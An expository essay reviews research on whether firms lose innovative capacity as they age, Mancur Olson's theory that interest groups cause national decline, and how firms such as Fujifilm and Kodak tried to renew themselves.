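Henderson's evidence came from the makers of one kind of machine. Other researchers have used larger samples to study whether firms in general decline with age. They found that older firms patent more, but that their inventions stay closer to their own earlier work and influence other firms less. Older firms also grow more slowly and become less profitable. It is less clear that they become worse at innovating, because many also put less effort into anything new.

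The usual explanation is structural inertia, the tendency of an organization's core features to change more slowly than its environment. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that reliable organizations are more likely to survive but are also hard to change. On this account, old firms are more rigid on average because the flexible ones have failed, even if no firm becomes more rigid as it ages.

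In other accounts, each firm becomes more rigid as its rules and commitments to outsiders accumulate. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014) adds another mechanism: people resist changing whatever they have lived with for a long time. Everyone in a new firm is a recent arrival, so the average length of service rises as the firm ages, even if people leave at a steady rate. Resistance therefore grows and the firm changes more slowly. Its staff then live with each feature for longer, which increases resistance again.

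### More patents, closer to home

Sørensen and Stuart (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, used patent citations to study semiconductor and biotechnology firms. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations show both where an invention came from and who used it later. Allowing for size, older firms patented at a higher rate, but they built more on their own previous patents and on older technology, and later inventors cited their work less. Sørensen and Stuart infer that as a firm ages, it produces inventions more efficiently but falls behind what its industry currently needs.

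Some of the rise in self-citation would happen even if firms never changed how they search, because an older firm has more patents of its own to cite. A firm that cites patents in its field at random will cite itself 1 percent of the time when it owns 1 percent of them, and 5 percent of the time when it owns 5 percent. The weaker influence on other inventors is harder to explain this way.

*Age-Related Structural Inertia* reanalyzes the biotechnology data by measuring how far each firm's technology moved in a year. It follows 61 firms that had a patent before 1987, and describes each patent by which of 2,458 technology subclasses it cites. The distance between two patents is the number of subclasses that only one of them cites, and a firm's speed depends on how far its new patents are from its closest old ones. Firms slowed down as they aged, compared with their own earlier years. The estimated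 speed fell by about one subclass a year in the youngest firms and by half as much at age ten. The decline leveled off at about age 20, but there were almost no data on older firms.

This comparison follows the same firms over time, so the deaths of flexible firms can't explain the result. But the formula for speed builds in some of the decline, because it divides the distance the new patents add by the number of patents in the whole portfolio. A new patent that differs from its closest predecessor in six subclasses gives a speed of 3 to a firm with one earlier patent and 0.2 to a firm with 29. The paper adjusts for the number of patents and reports similar results with other measures of speed, so the slowdown is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The paper also assumes, without testing, that biotechnology firms always change as fast as they can. If they don't, they could be choosing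 to move more slowly.

Carvalho, Draca and Kuhlen (2021), in *Exploration and Exploitation in US Technological Change*, measured exploration from the words in patents. They used 1,830 firms with about 1.86 million patents, some going back to 1920. A computer model sorted the words into topics, and they compared each year's mix of topics with the firm's average mix in all earlier years. If pᵢ is the share of topic i this year and qᵢ is its average past share, then

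exploration = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A firm that has always divided its patents equally between two topics scores 0 for exploration if it does so again this year, and about 0.53 bits (a unit of information) if 90 percent of this year's patents are in one of them. The estimates imply that a typical firm scores about 12 bits a year when new and 7 bits a year at age 40. Exploration also levels off earlier than the firm's market value does, which suggests that firms keep growing by exploiting what they found when young.

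Carvalho and colleagues report that age predicts exploration much better than size does. That is partly inevitable, since they used each firm's running total of exploration, which can only rise with age. A longer history also covers more topics, so new work is less surprising. There are large exceptions to the average decline. IBM, formed in the early 1920s, had its largest burst of exploration around the 1950s, when it moved from punched cards to digital technology.

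The quality of inventions also seems to fall as firms age. *Firm age and innovation* (Balasubramanian and Lee, 2008) found that the patents of older US public firms were of lower technical quality, especially in technologically active areas. It also estimated how much a firm's market value rises when its R&D intensity (research spending relative to its size) increases by 10 percent. That gain shrank by more than 3 percent with each additional year of age. At a compounded 3 percent a year, a gain of $100 million for a new firm would fall to about $74 million after ten years and $54 million after twenty.

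One likely reason is that older firms stay with the same technologies. *Age of U.S. public firms, proximity to the past patent portfolio* (2025) tested this by comparing each firm's patents with its own past ones. Its measure is 1 if a firm divides its work among technologies in the same proportions as before, and 0 if nothing overlaps. An earlier version of the paper, *Firm Age, Proximity to the Past R&D, and Innovation*, identifies this measure as cosine similarity. Staying close to the past accounted statistically for at least part of the effect of age. Firms that stayed closer also produced more inventions of lower quality. This doesn't prove that moving to a new field would raise quality, because the firms that moved may have done so after finding something promising.

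### Profits, growth and the chief executive's time

In *Firm Age and Performance* (2009), Loderer and Waelchli followed 10,930 listed US firms from 1978 to 2004 and compared each with the median firm in its industry in the same year. Newly listed firms started ahead of the median and then lost their lead.

| Measure | Newly listed firms, against the industry median | Lead lost after about |
|---|---|---|
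| Return on assets | 0.6 percentage points higher | 5 years |
| Sales growth | 7.1 points higher | 11 years |
| Profit margin | 2.9 points higher | 17 years |
| Overhead costs as a share of assets | 3.7 points lower | 9 years |

Return on assets fell by about 0.25 points a year for the first ten years after listing and by about 0.1 points a year after that. Firms usually list when they are doing well, which would explain some of the early fall. But Loderer and Waelchli found the same pattern when they excluded firms listed for less than ten years, and when they looked only at the large firms in the S&P 500. The age of the chief executive and directors did not explain the decline either.

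*Limited Managerial Attention and Corporate Aging* (Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli, 2013) focused on Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Among firms listed for more than five years, q fell by about 1 percent a year. Only 30 percent of firms ever exceeded the highest q of their first four years.

A falling q can be harmless. Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets and investors value it at $200 million because they expect it to expand, so its q is 2. It then raises another $100 million and builds the factories they were expecting. Investors now value it at $300 million, and its q is 1.5, although everything has gone to plan. The puzzle is why so few firms then find new opportunities to replace the ones they have used.

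Loderer and colleagues blame the limits of the chief executive's time. In their model, she divides her time between developing new business, which pays A if she makes the right decisions, and running the existing business, which pays B. More time improves her chance of being right, but by less and less. As an illustration, let e be the share of her time that she gives to new business, and let her chances of being right be √e there and √(1 − e) in the existing business. The expected payoff is then

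A√e + B√(1 − e)

which is highest when e/(1 − e) = (A/B)². If the two businesses are worth the same, she gives half her time to each and has a 71 percent chance of being right about the new one. If the existing business becomes worth twice as much, she gives the new one a fifth of her time, and her chance of being right about it drops to 45 percent. The firm gets worse at creating new business although its chief executive is as able as before.

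That choice could later make the firm less able to develop new business. Loderer and colleagues expect people who develop new business to lose status in such a firm and to prefer other employers. The firm also comes to attract chief executives who are good at running what it already has. The published version, *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities* (2017), puts more weight on the firm's formal structure, which it describes as suited to existing operations but too inflexible to generate new ones.

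The best evidence for their theory comes from changes that firms did not control. When cuts in import tariffs exposed firms to more competition, q fell more slowly with age. It also fell more slowly where state laws protected firms from hostile takeovers, the threat of which pushes managers toward results that shareholders can see. It fell faster in states that strictly enforced noncompete agreements, probably because older firms there found it harder to hire inventive people. The rate of decline thus depends partly on a firm's incentives and on whom it can recruit.

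Their evidence on efficiency is less settled. The 2009 paper found that costs rise with age, and Loderer and Waelchli's 2010 revision suggested that managers of older firms were also enriching themselves. The 2013 paper found instead that firms did not become less efficient or overpay their executives as they aged. Older firms spent less on research and investment and paid more to shareholders, as a firm might if it had few good projects left.

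### Do older firms fail more often?

If firms lost their ability to adapt as they aged, we would expect old firms to die at a higher rate than young ones. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 listed North American firms from 1950 to 2009 and found that the death rate hardly varied with age. Half of the firms disappeared within roughly ten years, whatever their starting age, so about a quarter would be left after twenty years and an eighth after thirty.

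"Death" here means a firm stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of these deaths, while bankruptcies and liquidations together caused only 8 percent. This definition therefore counts a successful firm as dead if it sells itself at a high price, but not a stagnant firm with plenty of cash.

A flat death rate can also hide firms that are becoming more fragile. Suppose half of all new firms have a 20 percent chance of dying each year and the other half have a 4 percent chance. The overall rate starts at 12 percent. After ten years most of the weak firms are gone, and the overall rate is about 6 percent, although no firm has become safer. If the overall rate stays flat in a population like this, the risk to individual firms must be rising.

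Studies of some industries have found that new firms are the most likely to fail, because they lack experience and relationships. In others, the risk peaks a little later, once the founders' money runs out, or rises again in old age. *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, by Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, attributes the late rise to changes in customers' tastes. In their model, a firm gets better at serving its customers as it ages, but its product gradually stops being what they want. The firm fails only after its income no longer covers its fixed costs and it has used up its reserves. They fitted the model to American microbreweries and to brewpubs, which brew beer and serve it on the premises, and found this obsolescence in the brewpubs.

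Such a decline is not inevitable. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* points out that an aging firm is certain to become obsolete only if it cannot change as fast as tastes do. High staff turnover makes that less likely, because fewer people have had time to grow attached to the old ways. Turnover has a similar benefit in March's simulation when reality changes.

In a study of Illinois banks, William Barnett and Morten Hansen argued that a bank facing competition looks for ways to improve, which pushes its rivals to improve and puts pressure back on the first bank. They called this the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Banks with recent experience of competition were less likely to fail. Experience from the distant past made failure more likely, which they attributed to a competency trap. Competing with many different generations of rivals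 was also harmful, perhaps because the lessons from one generation did not suit the next.

A long record of learning can hurt a firm when the lessons are old. The findings on banks are some of the best evidence that the competency trap affects real organizations, but they don't show that the banks had become worse at learning. A bank that still learned well could have failed because its methods suited competitors that no longer existed.

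### Large firms and breakthroughs

Old firms are often large, and large firms still produce most of the important inventions. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to all US private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They classed patents as breakthroughs if they differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Firms with more than 10,000 workers had about 70 percent of breakthrough patents at both the beginning and the end of the period.

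Fort and colleagues also found no sign that research had become less productive within firms. Early in the period, a firm that doubled its R&D spending later produced about 20 percent more patents. By the 2010s, such a firm produced about 39 percent more. For all firms combined, patents per dollar of R&D rose, but the ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which most studies of firm aging use.

These results are strong evidence against a general decline in corporate research, but they don't measure how firms change with age. The firms with more than 10,000 workers in 2017 were not all the same as those in 1977. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent to 12 percent, so many of the later breakthroughs must have come from newer firms or old firms that had moved into other businesses.

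A lower average quality of inventions also doesn't have to mean lower ability. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invention Value, Inventive Capability and the Large Firm Advantage*, studied 2,786 public corporations and found that larger firms' inventions were worth more to them but were of lower average quality, as measured by citations. Their model explains how both can be true. A firm ranks its possible projects from best to worst, and the quality of the nth is A − bn. The firm captures a share v of each invention's value, and the cost of one more project is dn. It does best by carrying out

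n = vA / (d + bv)

projects, with an average quality of A − bn/2.

Suppose a small firm and a large firm are equally inventive, with A = 12, b = 1 and d = 1. The small firm captures 20 percent of the value of its inventions, so it carries out two projects with an average quality of 11. The large firm captures 50 percent because it has better factories and sales channels, so it carries out four projects with an average quality of 10. Its average is lower only because it can also make money from weaker ideas.

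The same reasoning may apply to age. An older firm with an established brand and many customers can profit from small improvements that a new firm would ignore. Older firms would then produce more patents, but of lower average quality, as the studies of age found. This would not explain why older firms also stay closer to their past work.

### Separating age from everything else

Sørensen and Stuart adjusted for size, as did most of the other studies, but founding date is harder to separate from age. A firm's age is the current year minus its founding year, so no study can change one of the three while holding the other two fixed. In 1990, a ten-year-old firm founded in 1980 might have seemed more inventive than a 40-year-old firm founded in 1950 because it started with newer technology, and it might stay more inventive at 40. Firms founded at different times do differ in other ways. *On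 the Mortality of Companies* (2022) reports that survival fell more steeply in data from 1947 to 1954 than among companies started since 1994.

Comparing each firm with its own past removes differences in founding date, but every firm ages as the calendar advances, so industry-wide changes can look like aging. In the reanalysis of biotechnology firms, the initial slowdown was about three times as steep with this method as when firms were compared with others in the same year.

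Takeovers could also make performance appear to fall with age even if no firm declines. If buyers prefer young firms and remove the weak ones, the young firms left in the data will look better than the old ones. Loderer and Waelchli tested this by looking only at firms that were already doing better than their industry's median, where the removal of weak firms should matter less, and found that performance still fell with age.

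Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation because a firm can patent an invention and never use it. *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization* (2026) gives the example of Kodak, whose engineers patented a digital camera in 1977. Managers kept it out of Kodak's products for fear of hurting film sales. A patent count would have recorded Kodak's success at exploring without showing that it chose not to use what it found. Citation counts are also imperfect because recent patents have had less time to be cited. In *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data*, Lerner and Seru (2017) warn that the complexities of patent data can mislead researchers.

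Finally, an older firm may sensibly let others explore. Stuart's *How Organizational Aging Affects Innovation*, in strategy+business, compares two companies that sold groceries online. Webvan spent $1.2 billion building a delivery service and went out of business. Royal Ahold, an established supermarket owner, waited until 2000 and then bought a stake in Peapod, an online grocer, for less than a tenth of what Webvan lost. Royal Ahold would have scored badly on any measure of exploration in the 1990s.

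### Refinement or lost capacity?

Younger firms in the same industries were producing more influential patents at the same time, and Balasubramanian and Lee found the largest effect of age in the most active fields, so a general shortage of good ideas can't explain these results. Good ideas could still be running out in a firm's own specialty, even if they aren't in its industry as a whole. Changed conditions explain some of the rest, especially for the Illinois banks and the brewpubs.

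A study would have to compare old and young firms on a new problem at equal effort to show a lost capacity to improve, and none of these studies does. Effort clearly differs with age, since Carvalho and colleagues found that research spending as a share of sales falls from about 10 percent in new firms until firms are about 40 years old. Balasubramanian and Lee come closest to holding effort fixed, because they measured the gain from additional research. But most of an older firm's research probably goes into familiar problems, and its market value also depends on its competitors and customers.

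So the data show a shift toward refinement much more clearly than a loss of ability. Stuart's account of combinatorial chemistry hints at a real loss. In the early 1990s, this method let drug companies explore potential drugs by computer. Chemists at the large companies felt threatened by it, and internal politics kept it from getting money. By the time these companies wanted experts in the method, they had trouble recruiting them. Eli Lilly solved the problem in 1994 by buying a company that already had the expertise.

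The tariff cuts are the closest thing to a test of what happens when older firms have to try harder. After the cuts, the decline in q became less steep, which suggests that many of these firms could still find new opportunities. But stock market values are only indirect evidence of this, and the average could hide firms that had lost the ability to do so.

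## Olson's account of declining nations

The economist Mancur Olson attributed the decline of whole countries to the kind of internal politics that held back combinatorial chemistry at large drug companies. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that stable societies gradually accumulate organizations that fight over how to divide the country's income. These include unions, professional bodies, farm lobbies and groups of firms that fix prices. Olson claimed that these organizations slow a society's adaptation and growth, and he called the result institutional sclerosis.

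### Why small groups organize first

Olson's argument starts from his earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a lobby wins a tariff, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing toward the campaign. Each firm would therefore prefer to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

Small groups overcome this problem more easily. Suppose a tariff would be worth $30 million a year to steelmakers, and a campaign for it would cost $6 million. If the industry has three equal firms, each would gain $10 million a year, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. With 3,000 equal firms, each would gain $10,000 a year, and none would pay for the campaign alone. If the tariff costs 50 million households a dollar each, no household has much reason to spend an afternoon opposing it.

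Large groups have to reward people for joining or punish them for staying out. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007), a review of research on Olson's theory, mentions cheap insurance as a reward and social exclusion or violence as punishments. Arranging these takes able leaders and some luck. Olson gives an example in *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, his short version of the book, published in Resources. Jimmy Hoffa, later the head of the Teamsters union, organized a warehouse when a load of ripe strawberries had arrived on a hot day and the employer needed the workers to ship it at once.

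Such opportunities are rare, so groups form slowly. Greenspun's *How Rich Countries Die* (2009) dates the first modern British trade union to 1851, generations after the Industrial Revolution began. Once a group exists, it tends to last, partly because its officers want to keep their jobs. Olson concluded that groups keep accumulating unless a war, revolution or occupation destroys them.

### Taking a larger share

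An organized group can make its members richer by helping the economy grow or by getting them a larger share of what the country already produces. Suppose the members receive 1 percent of national income. A reform that raises national income by $200 million would bring them only $2 million, so they would not spend $5 million campaigning for it. A subsidy might transfer $10 million to them from everyone else but reduce national income by $200 million by keeping workers and capital in the wrong industry. The members would bear 1 percent of that loss, or $2 million, and gain $8 million overall.

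In general, a group with a share s of national income gains from a transfer T that reduces national income by L as long as

T > s × L

A group with a 1 percent share gains unless the country loses at least a hundred times as much as the group receives. The members in the example would still want their $10 million if it cost the country $900 million. A larger group has more reason to be careful with the same subsidy because it bears more of the country's loss.

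| Group's share of national income | Transfer received | Group's part of the $200 million loss | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million gain |
| 5% | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| 50% | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million loss |

Greenspun applies the same reasoning to the US Congress, where a district pays about 1/435 of the cost of whatever its representative gets for it. Olson compared narrow interest groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who break more than they win. He called groups that include a large part of society "encompassing" and expected them to do less damage.

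Olson argues that groups slow growth by delaying change. A new machine may upset an agreement on wages or prices that took years to negotiate, and everyone with a stake in the agreement then has to bargain again. If a proposal needs the consent of 20 groups and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the proposal has a 12 percent chance of going ahead. Waste alone does not explain slower growth, because a subsidy that wastes 1 percent of national income makes a country 1 percent poorer, but after that its income can grow as fast as before.

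Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) connects this to the difficulty of building in the United States today. It quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on parklets, small seating areas that replace parking spaces. They raise reasonable concerns about fire safety, lost revenue for the transport agency and access for disabled people, but the outcome pleases hardly anyone. Klein mainly blames officials' fear of being held responsible if something goes wrong, so his example supports Olson's point about slow decisions better than Olson's point about transfers.

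### Britain, Germany and Japan

Olson's main example was Britain, which had grown slowly since the late nineteenth century under nearly free markets, a welfare state and Margaret Thatcher's early government. He thought economic ideology could not explain such a long decline and blamed Britain's long history of stability and freedom from invasion. He argued that West Germany and Japan grew very fast after the Second World War because dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed their interest groups. South Korea and Taiwan also grew fast, and as Japanese colonies they had not been free to develop independent organizations.

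The usual objection is that Germany and Japan were catching up. A poor country can grow quickly by rebuilding what it has lost and copying technology that richer countries already use. According to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, Japan's income per person rose from about 20 percent of the American level in 1950 to nearly 70 percent in 1973. Germany's, counting East and West together, rose from about 40 percent to just over 70 percent, while Britain's was just over 70 percent in both years.

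Germany and Japan therefore ended up roughly where Britain already was, and catching up could account for most of the difference in growth. But it doesn't explain why Britain, which also had room to catch up with the United States, got no closer in 23 years and fell behind France. Olson's theory is one possible answer. Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest associations and economic growth*, cite another from the political scientist David Cameron, who emphasized how each country's position in the world economy changed and how its government responded.

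Britain later posed a different problem for the theory. *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* (Rosser, 2007) points out that, without an invasion or a revolution, Thatcher's governments broke the power of interest groups and the economy regained its dynamism. This is good evidence that a stable democracy can escape decline, but it does not refute the claim that interest groups slow growth. Olson himself had proposed peaceful remedies, including freer trade and the repeal of special-interest laws.

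Olson's older examples show the mechanism more directly. In preindustrial Europe, guilds of merchants and master craftsmen restricted production in many towns. When governments removed barriers to trade between towns, consumers could buy goods made elsewhere, and industry grew in villages, suburbs and new towns where guilds had no power. Larger markets also encourage growth by, for example, making bigger factories worthwhile, so the size of these booms doesn't show how much harm the guilds had done. But the new industries' locations suggest that people could still improve production where guilds couldn't stop them.

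### The American states and later tests

Comparing US states avoids some of the differences between countries, because the states share a currency, a national government and a common market. Olson measured a state's age from the date it joined the Union. He counted the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War instead, because he thought they had rebuilt their institutions afterward. This makes Georgia, one of the original thirteen states, younger than Ohio. Older states had more union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly.

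Later researchers have disagreed about whether this pattern holds. Oates and Wallis (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data covering the whole twentieth century, whereas Olson had used data from the 1960s, and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Only one version of their analysis supported him, and it assumed that the forces he described caused all movement of people between states. Arizona's economy grows whether workers leave Michigan because union rules cost them their jobs, which would support Olson, or because they want sunshine, which would not. Oates and Wallis considered this ambiguity a formidable obstacle to any test.

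Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured the states' interest groups more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and found effects quite different from those Olson expected. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (1989), Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen objected that this analysis gave too much weight to the size of interest groups and left out important outside influences. Gray and Lowery defended their analysis in the same exchange.

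Heckelman reviewed more than 50 studies of institutional sclerosis and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported." Statistical tests and histories of individual countries supported it about equally. But only a handful of the studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more interest groups. Many of the others looked only at the relationship between stability and growth. Slower growth in long-stable societies would fit Olson's theory, but it could also have other causes, such as less room to catch up.

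*Interest Groups and Economic Performance* did count groups, using the German parliament's list of registered lobbies from 1973 to 2006. It found that the number of groups had an important effect on growth and inflation. But with 34 years of data from one country, two long-term trends can easily coincide without either causing the other.

Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined the published statistical results to see whether study design affected the findings. Hager concluded that the theory may be too broad and complex for such methods, and that a proper test would also have to examine each country's institutions. So the evidence moderately supports the idea that entrenched interests can slow growth, but support for a general law that stable countries decline is much weaker.

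### Do groups accumulate, and do they always do harm?

The evidence counts against the claim that groups keep accumulating. Unger and van Waarden report that the number of trade unions peaked in Britain in 1920, in Sweden in 1931 and in the Netherlands in 1932. By 1985, Britain had about a quarter as many unions as in 1920, largely because of mergers. The average British union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to 26,887 in the early 1980s. In the United States, the number of trade associations leveled off as closures caught up with foundings.

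Even where groups multiply, stability may not be the cause. Bischoff (2003) argues in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups* that economic development could produce the same increase. A richer economy has more industries and professions, and each may form its own association.

War did not eliminate interest groups as thoroughly as Olson supposed, either. In 1985, the average business association was 67 years old in West Germany and 58 in Britain. An association's age includes that of its direct predecessors, so one that the Nazis abolished and its members later revived counts as old. The figures show that many German associations returned, but not that they kept their earlier privileges. Governments also created new associations in wartime to help ration materials and organize production. In the Netherlands, businesses founded 279 national trade associations in 1915–19,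 compared with 100 in the previous five years.

The wars did make some organizations broader. Germany had eight national union federations in 1933 and four in 1950, and the largest federation's share of union members rose from 67 to 92 percent. This fits Olson's idea that encompassing groups do less damage. Another possible explanation for Germany's recovery, then, is that the war merged interest groups, even though it did not get rid of them.

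Pyle and Solanko (2013), in *The composition and interests of Russia's business lobbies*, tested the idea more directly by asking managers of Russian business lobbies and of their member firms what policies they wanted. The answers supported Olson's prediction that lobbies representing a wider range of industries are less inclined to seek subsidies, tariffs and limits on competition. The surveys did not measure how those policies affected the economy.

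Olson also used encompassing groups to explain why Sweden had become rich despite its long stability and strong unions and employers' associations. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher can blame narrow groups if a stable country stagnates and call its groups encompassing if it prospers. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify the groups before looking at growth. Unger and van Waarden add that Olson never explained why encompassing groups arise where they do, even though large groups should take the longest to organize.

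Competing groups can also limit each other's influence. Steelmakers want tariffs on imported steel, but carmakers, who buy steel, oppose them. A government agency that deals with only one powerful industry is easier for that industry to control than an agency that hears from several with conflicting aims. More interest groups can therefore cause more gridlock but also reduce the control that any one of them has. Besides lobbying, many European associations help their members with production and solve problems that markets handle badly.

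### Separate interests in countries and firms

In Olson's account, a declining country's capacity to improve falls because people who would lose from an innovation can block it, so the same effort leads to less change. This can happen without anyone forgetting how to improve things. The country's engineers may be as skilled as engineers elsewhere, and everyone may agree on which technology is better.

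Better information would help an architecture office in a competency trap, but it would not remove an interest group's reason to resist. Compensating the group for its loss might remove that reason. In the subsidy example, ending the program would cost the group $8 million and benefit everyone else by $208 million, so everyone else could pay the group $20 million to accept this and still gain $188 million. But free riding makes it hard to collect that payment from millions of people, and the group may not trust a government to keep paying after the subsidy ends.

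A similar conflict can occur inside a firm, where departments defend their budgets. Suppose a division makes up a tenth of a company, and a new product would take $2 million a year from it but earn the company as a whole an extra $15 million. If the division gets a tenth of that $15 million, it loses $500,000 by cooperating. Its managers can resist without openly opposing the product, for instance by asking for another study or keeping their best engineers on existing work.

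In Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations, the self-interested managers who accidentally moved a firm off a local peak could act without each other's consent. If their departments had been able to block each other, the firm would have been more likely to stay on that peak.

Firms have remedies that countries lack. A chief executive can close a department, move its staff, or give its managers a more encompassing interest by tying their pay to the whole company's profits. But the chief executive needs accurate information to do this, and often has to get it from the departments concerned. A firm that fails to solve the problem can also lose its market to a competitor.

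The data on aging firms are mixed evidence that internal politics causes decline. Loderer and colleagues found a benefit from tariff cuts, which fits Olson's case for freer trade. But they found a similar benefit from laws against hostile takeovers, which protect managers. If managers defending their own positions were the main cause of decline, those laws should have made it worse.

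## Established firms that renewed themselves

In 2000, Fujifilm got about 60 percent of its sales and two-thirds of its profit from photographic products. Digital photography destroyed most of that business within ten years, but the company made a record profit in the year to March 2015, according to Photoxels' *Fujifilm New Book Innovating Out of Crisis*. Cases like this are the strongest evidence that successful firms don't have to decline. Researchers often explain them by ambidexterity, the ability to exploit and explore at the same time. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) offered it as a way to resolve the innovator's dilemma.

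### Separate units and divided time

Firms try to become ambidextrous in two main ways. In structural ambidexterity, a firm gives a new business its own unit, with its own staff, procedures and culture, while the same senior executives oversee both it and the old business. In contextual ambidexterity, people divide their own time between refining current work and trying new things. Google, for example, long encouraged its engineers to spend a fifth of their time on projects they chose themselves. This approach is easy to set up, but an engineer with a deadline on Friday will tend to put off a project that might produce results in two years.

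A separate unit can fail if it is too isolated from the rest of the firm. In 1995, USA Today set up an online news service on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. The newspaper's executives saw the service as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of money and lost talented people. In 2000 the publisher, Tom Curley, replaced its head. The print, online and television units kept their own staff and ways of working, but their leaders began to meet every day to share stories. Curley also dismissed 40 percent of his executive team and tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three units, which gave them, in Olson's terms, a more encompassing interest.

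In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman compared this design with others in 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries.

| How the firm organized the project | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Within the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| A team from several departments, outside the usual chain of command | 9 | None |
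| An independent unit without support from senior management | 4 | None |
| A separate unit under the existing senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

Eight projects began with another design and later switched to a separate unit under senior management, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from that design, and two of them got much worse. These comparisons are more convincing than the table because they follow each project over time. But a firm that reorganizes a struggling project often changes other things too, as Curley did when he replaced the online service's head.

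O'Reilly and Tushman found one exception, which was that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the new product was meant to replace an existing one directly. Cannibalization should be strongest in these cases, so Christensen's theory and Igami's simulation would most favor a separate unit there. The exception must rest on very few projects, since only about two of the seven run by ordinary departments succeeded.

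Larger samples suggest a much smaller benefit. Junni and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies in *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*. Their corrected estimate of the correlation between ambidexterity and performance was only 0.06, according to *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019). If both were normally distributed, about 52 percent of the more ambidextrous half of firms would perform above the median, compared with 48 percent of the other half.

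Even that may overstate the benefit. Junni and colleagues found stronger effects in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance, and a manager who thinks the firm is doing well may rate it highly on everything. But *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014) combined 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms and reported strong effects on performance, so the size of the benefit is unsettled.

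The best design probably depends on the industry. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, which draws on 114 studies of 33,492 organizations, found that separate units helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries, but that service firms did better without them.

### Fujifilm and Kodak

Fujifilm and Kodak both lost their market for film as demand fell, although they were still excellent at making it. Making color film meant coating a wide roll of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, at 300 feet per minute. Shih (2016) writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had enough expertise and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. A digital camera, by contrast, needed parts that any good engineer could buy.

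*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey* found in company records and interviews that by 1978 Kodak had forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. Although managers had kept an early digital camera from becoming a product, by the mid-1990s the company had a separate digital division that was free of the film business's assets and practices. Shih ran the division from 1997 to 2003, so he has a reason to defend its record, but other historians agree that Kodak became a leader in digital cameras. The cameras earned little because so many firms could make them, and smartphones soon replaced most of them.

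Kodak also tried to move into other industries. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that Kodak spent more than 5 percent of its revenue on research from 1966 to 2006, a total of $28.7 billion. In 1975 it introduced a fast plain-paper copier after 12 years of development. In 1988 it bought a drug company, Sterling Drug, for $5.1 billion, hoping to turn its library of 500,000 chemical compounds into medicines. By 1991, copiers and drugs made up more than two-fifths of Kodak's sales, which left it no more dependent on photography than Fujifilm was in 2000.

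Kodak then gave up most of this diversification. Because of competition, the copiers barely broke even, and the purchase of Sterling had left the company with expensive debt. Between 1994 and 1996, it disposed of copiers, drugs and its chemical subsidiary to concentrate on photography. It went bankrupt in 2012.

In 2004, Fujifilm's chief executive, Shigetaka Komori, began a restructuring that assumed film would disappear. The Shashi's *Restructuring for the death of the core business* emphasizes that no financial crisis forced him to do it. He looked for new uses for the company's expertise.

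| Skill | What Kodak did with it | What Fujifilm did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Expanded into drugs in the 1980s and sold the business by 1996 | Sold skincare products from 2007 and bought a drug company in 2008 |
| Making and coating thin plastic film | Used it mainly for photography | Made materials for flat screens |
| Imaging | Made copiers and digital cameras | Made digital cameras, and copiers through a joint venture with Xerox |

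Fujifilm's move into skincare drew on its expertise in film. Photographic film contains gelatin, which comes from collagen, a protein also found in skin, and Fujifilm's chemists had long worked on preventing the oxidation that makes photographs fade. The company also already made the kind of clear, even plastic film that screens needed. But much of the business knowledge was not useful outside the film business. Kodak's relationships with the shops that sold and developed film, for instance, were worth little once people stopped buying film.

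According to *Fuji statement commitment to film*, a discussion among photographers, film fell from 19 percent of Fujifilm's sales in fiscal 2000 to less than 1 percent in fiscal 2011. The 60 percent figure is larger because it includes other photographic products. These shares make the change look faster than it was, because in 2001 Fujifilm raised its stake in Fuji Xerox, the copier venture it had set up in 1962, from half to three-quarters. That brought all of the venture's sales into Fujifilm's accounts and immediately lowered film's share. According to Fortune's *Fujifilm Says It Will Cut 10,000 Jobs at Its Xerox Joint Venture* (2018), Fuji Xerox still provided nearly half of Fujifilm's sales and operating profit that year. A large part of the renewal therefore came from a business that Fujifilm had started four decades before it needed to replace film.

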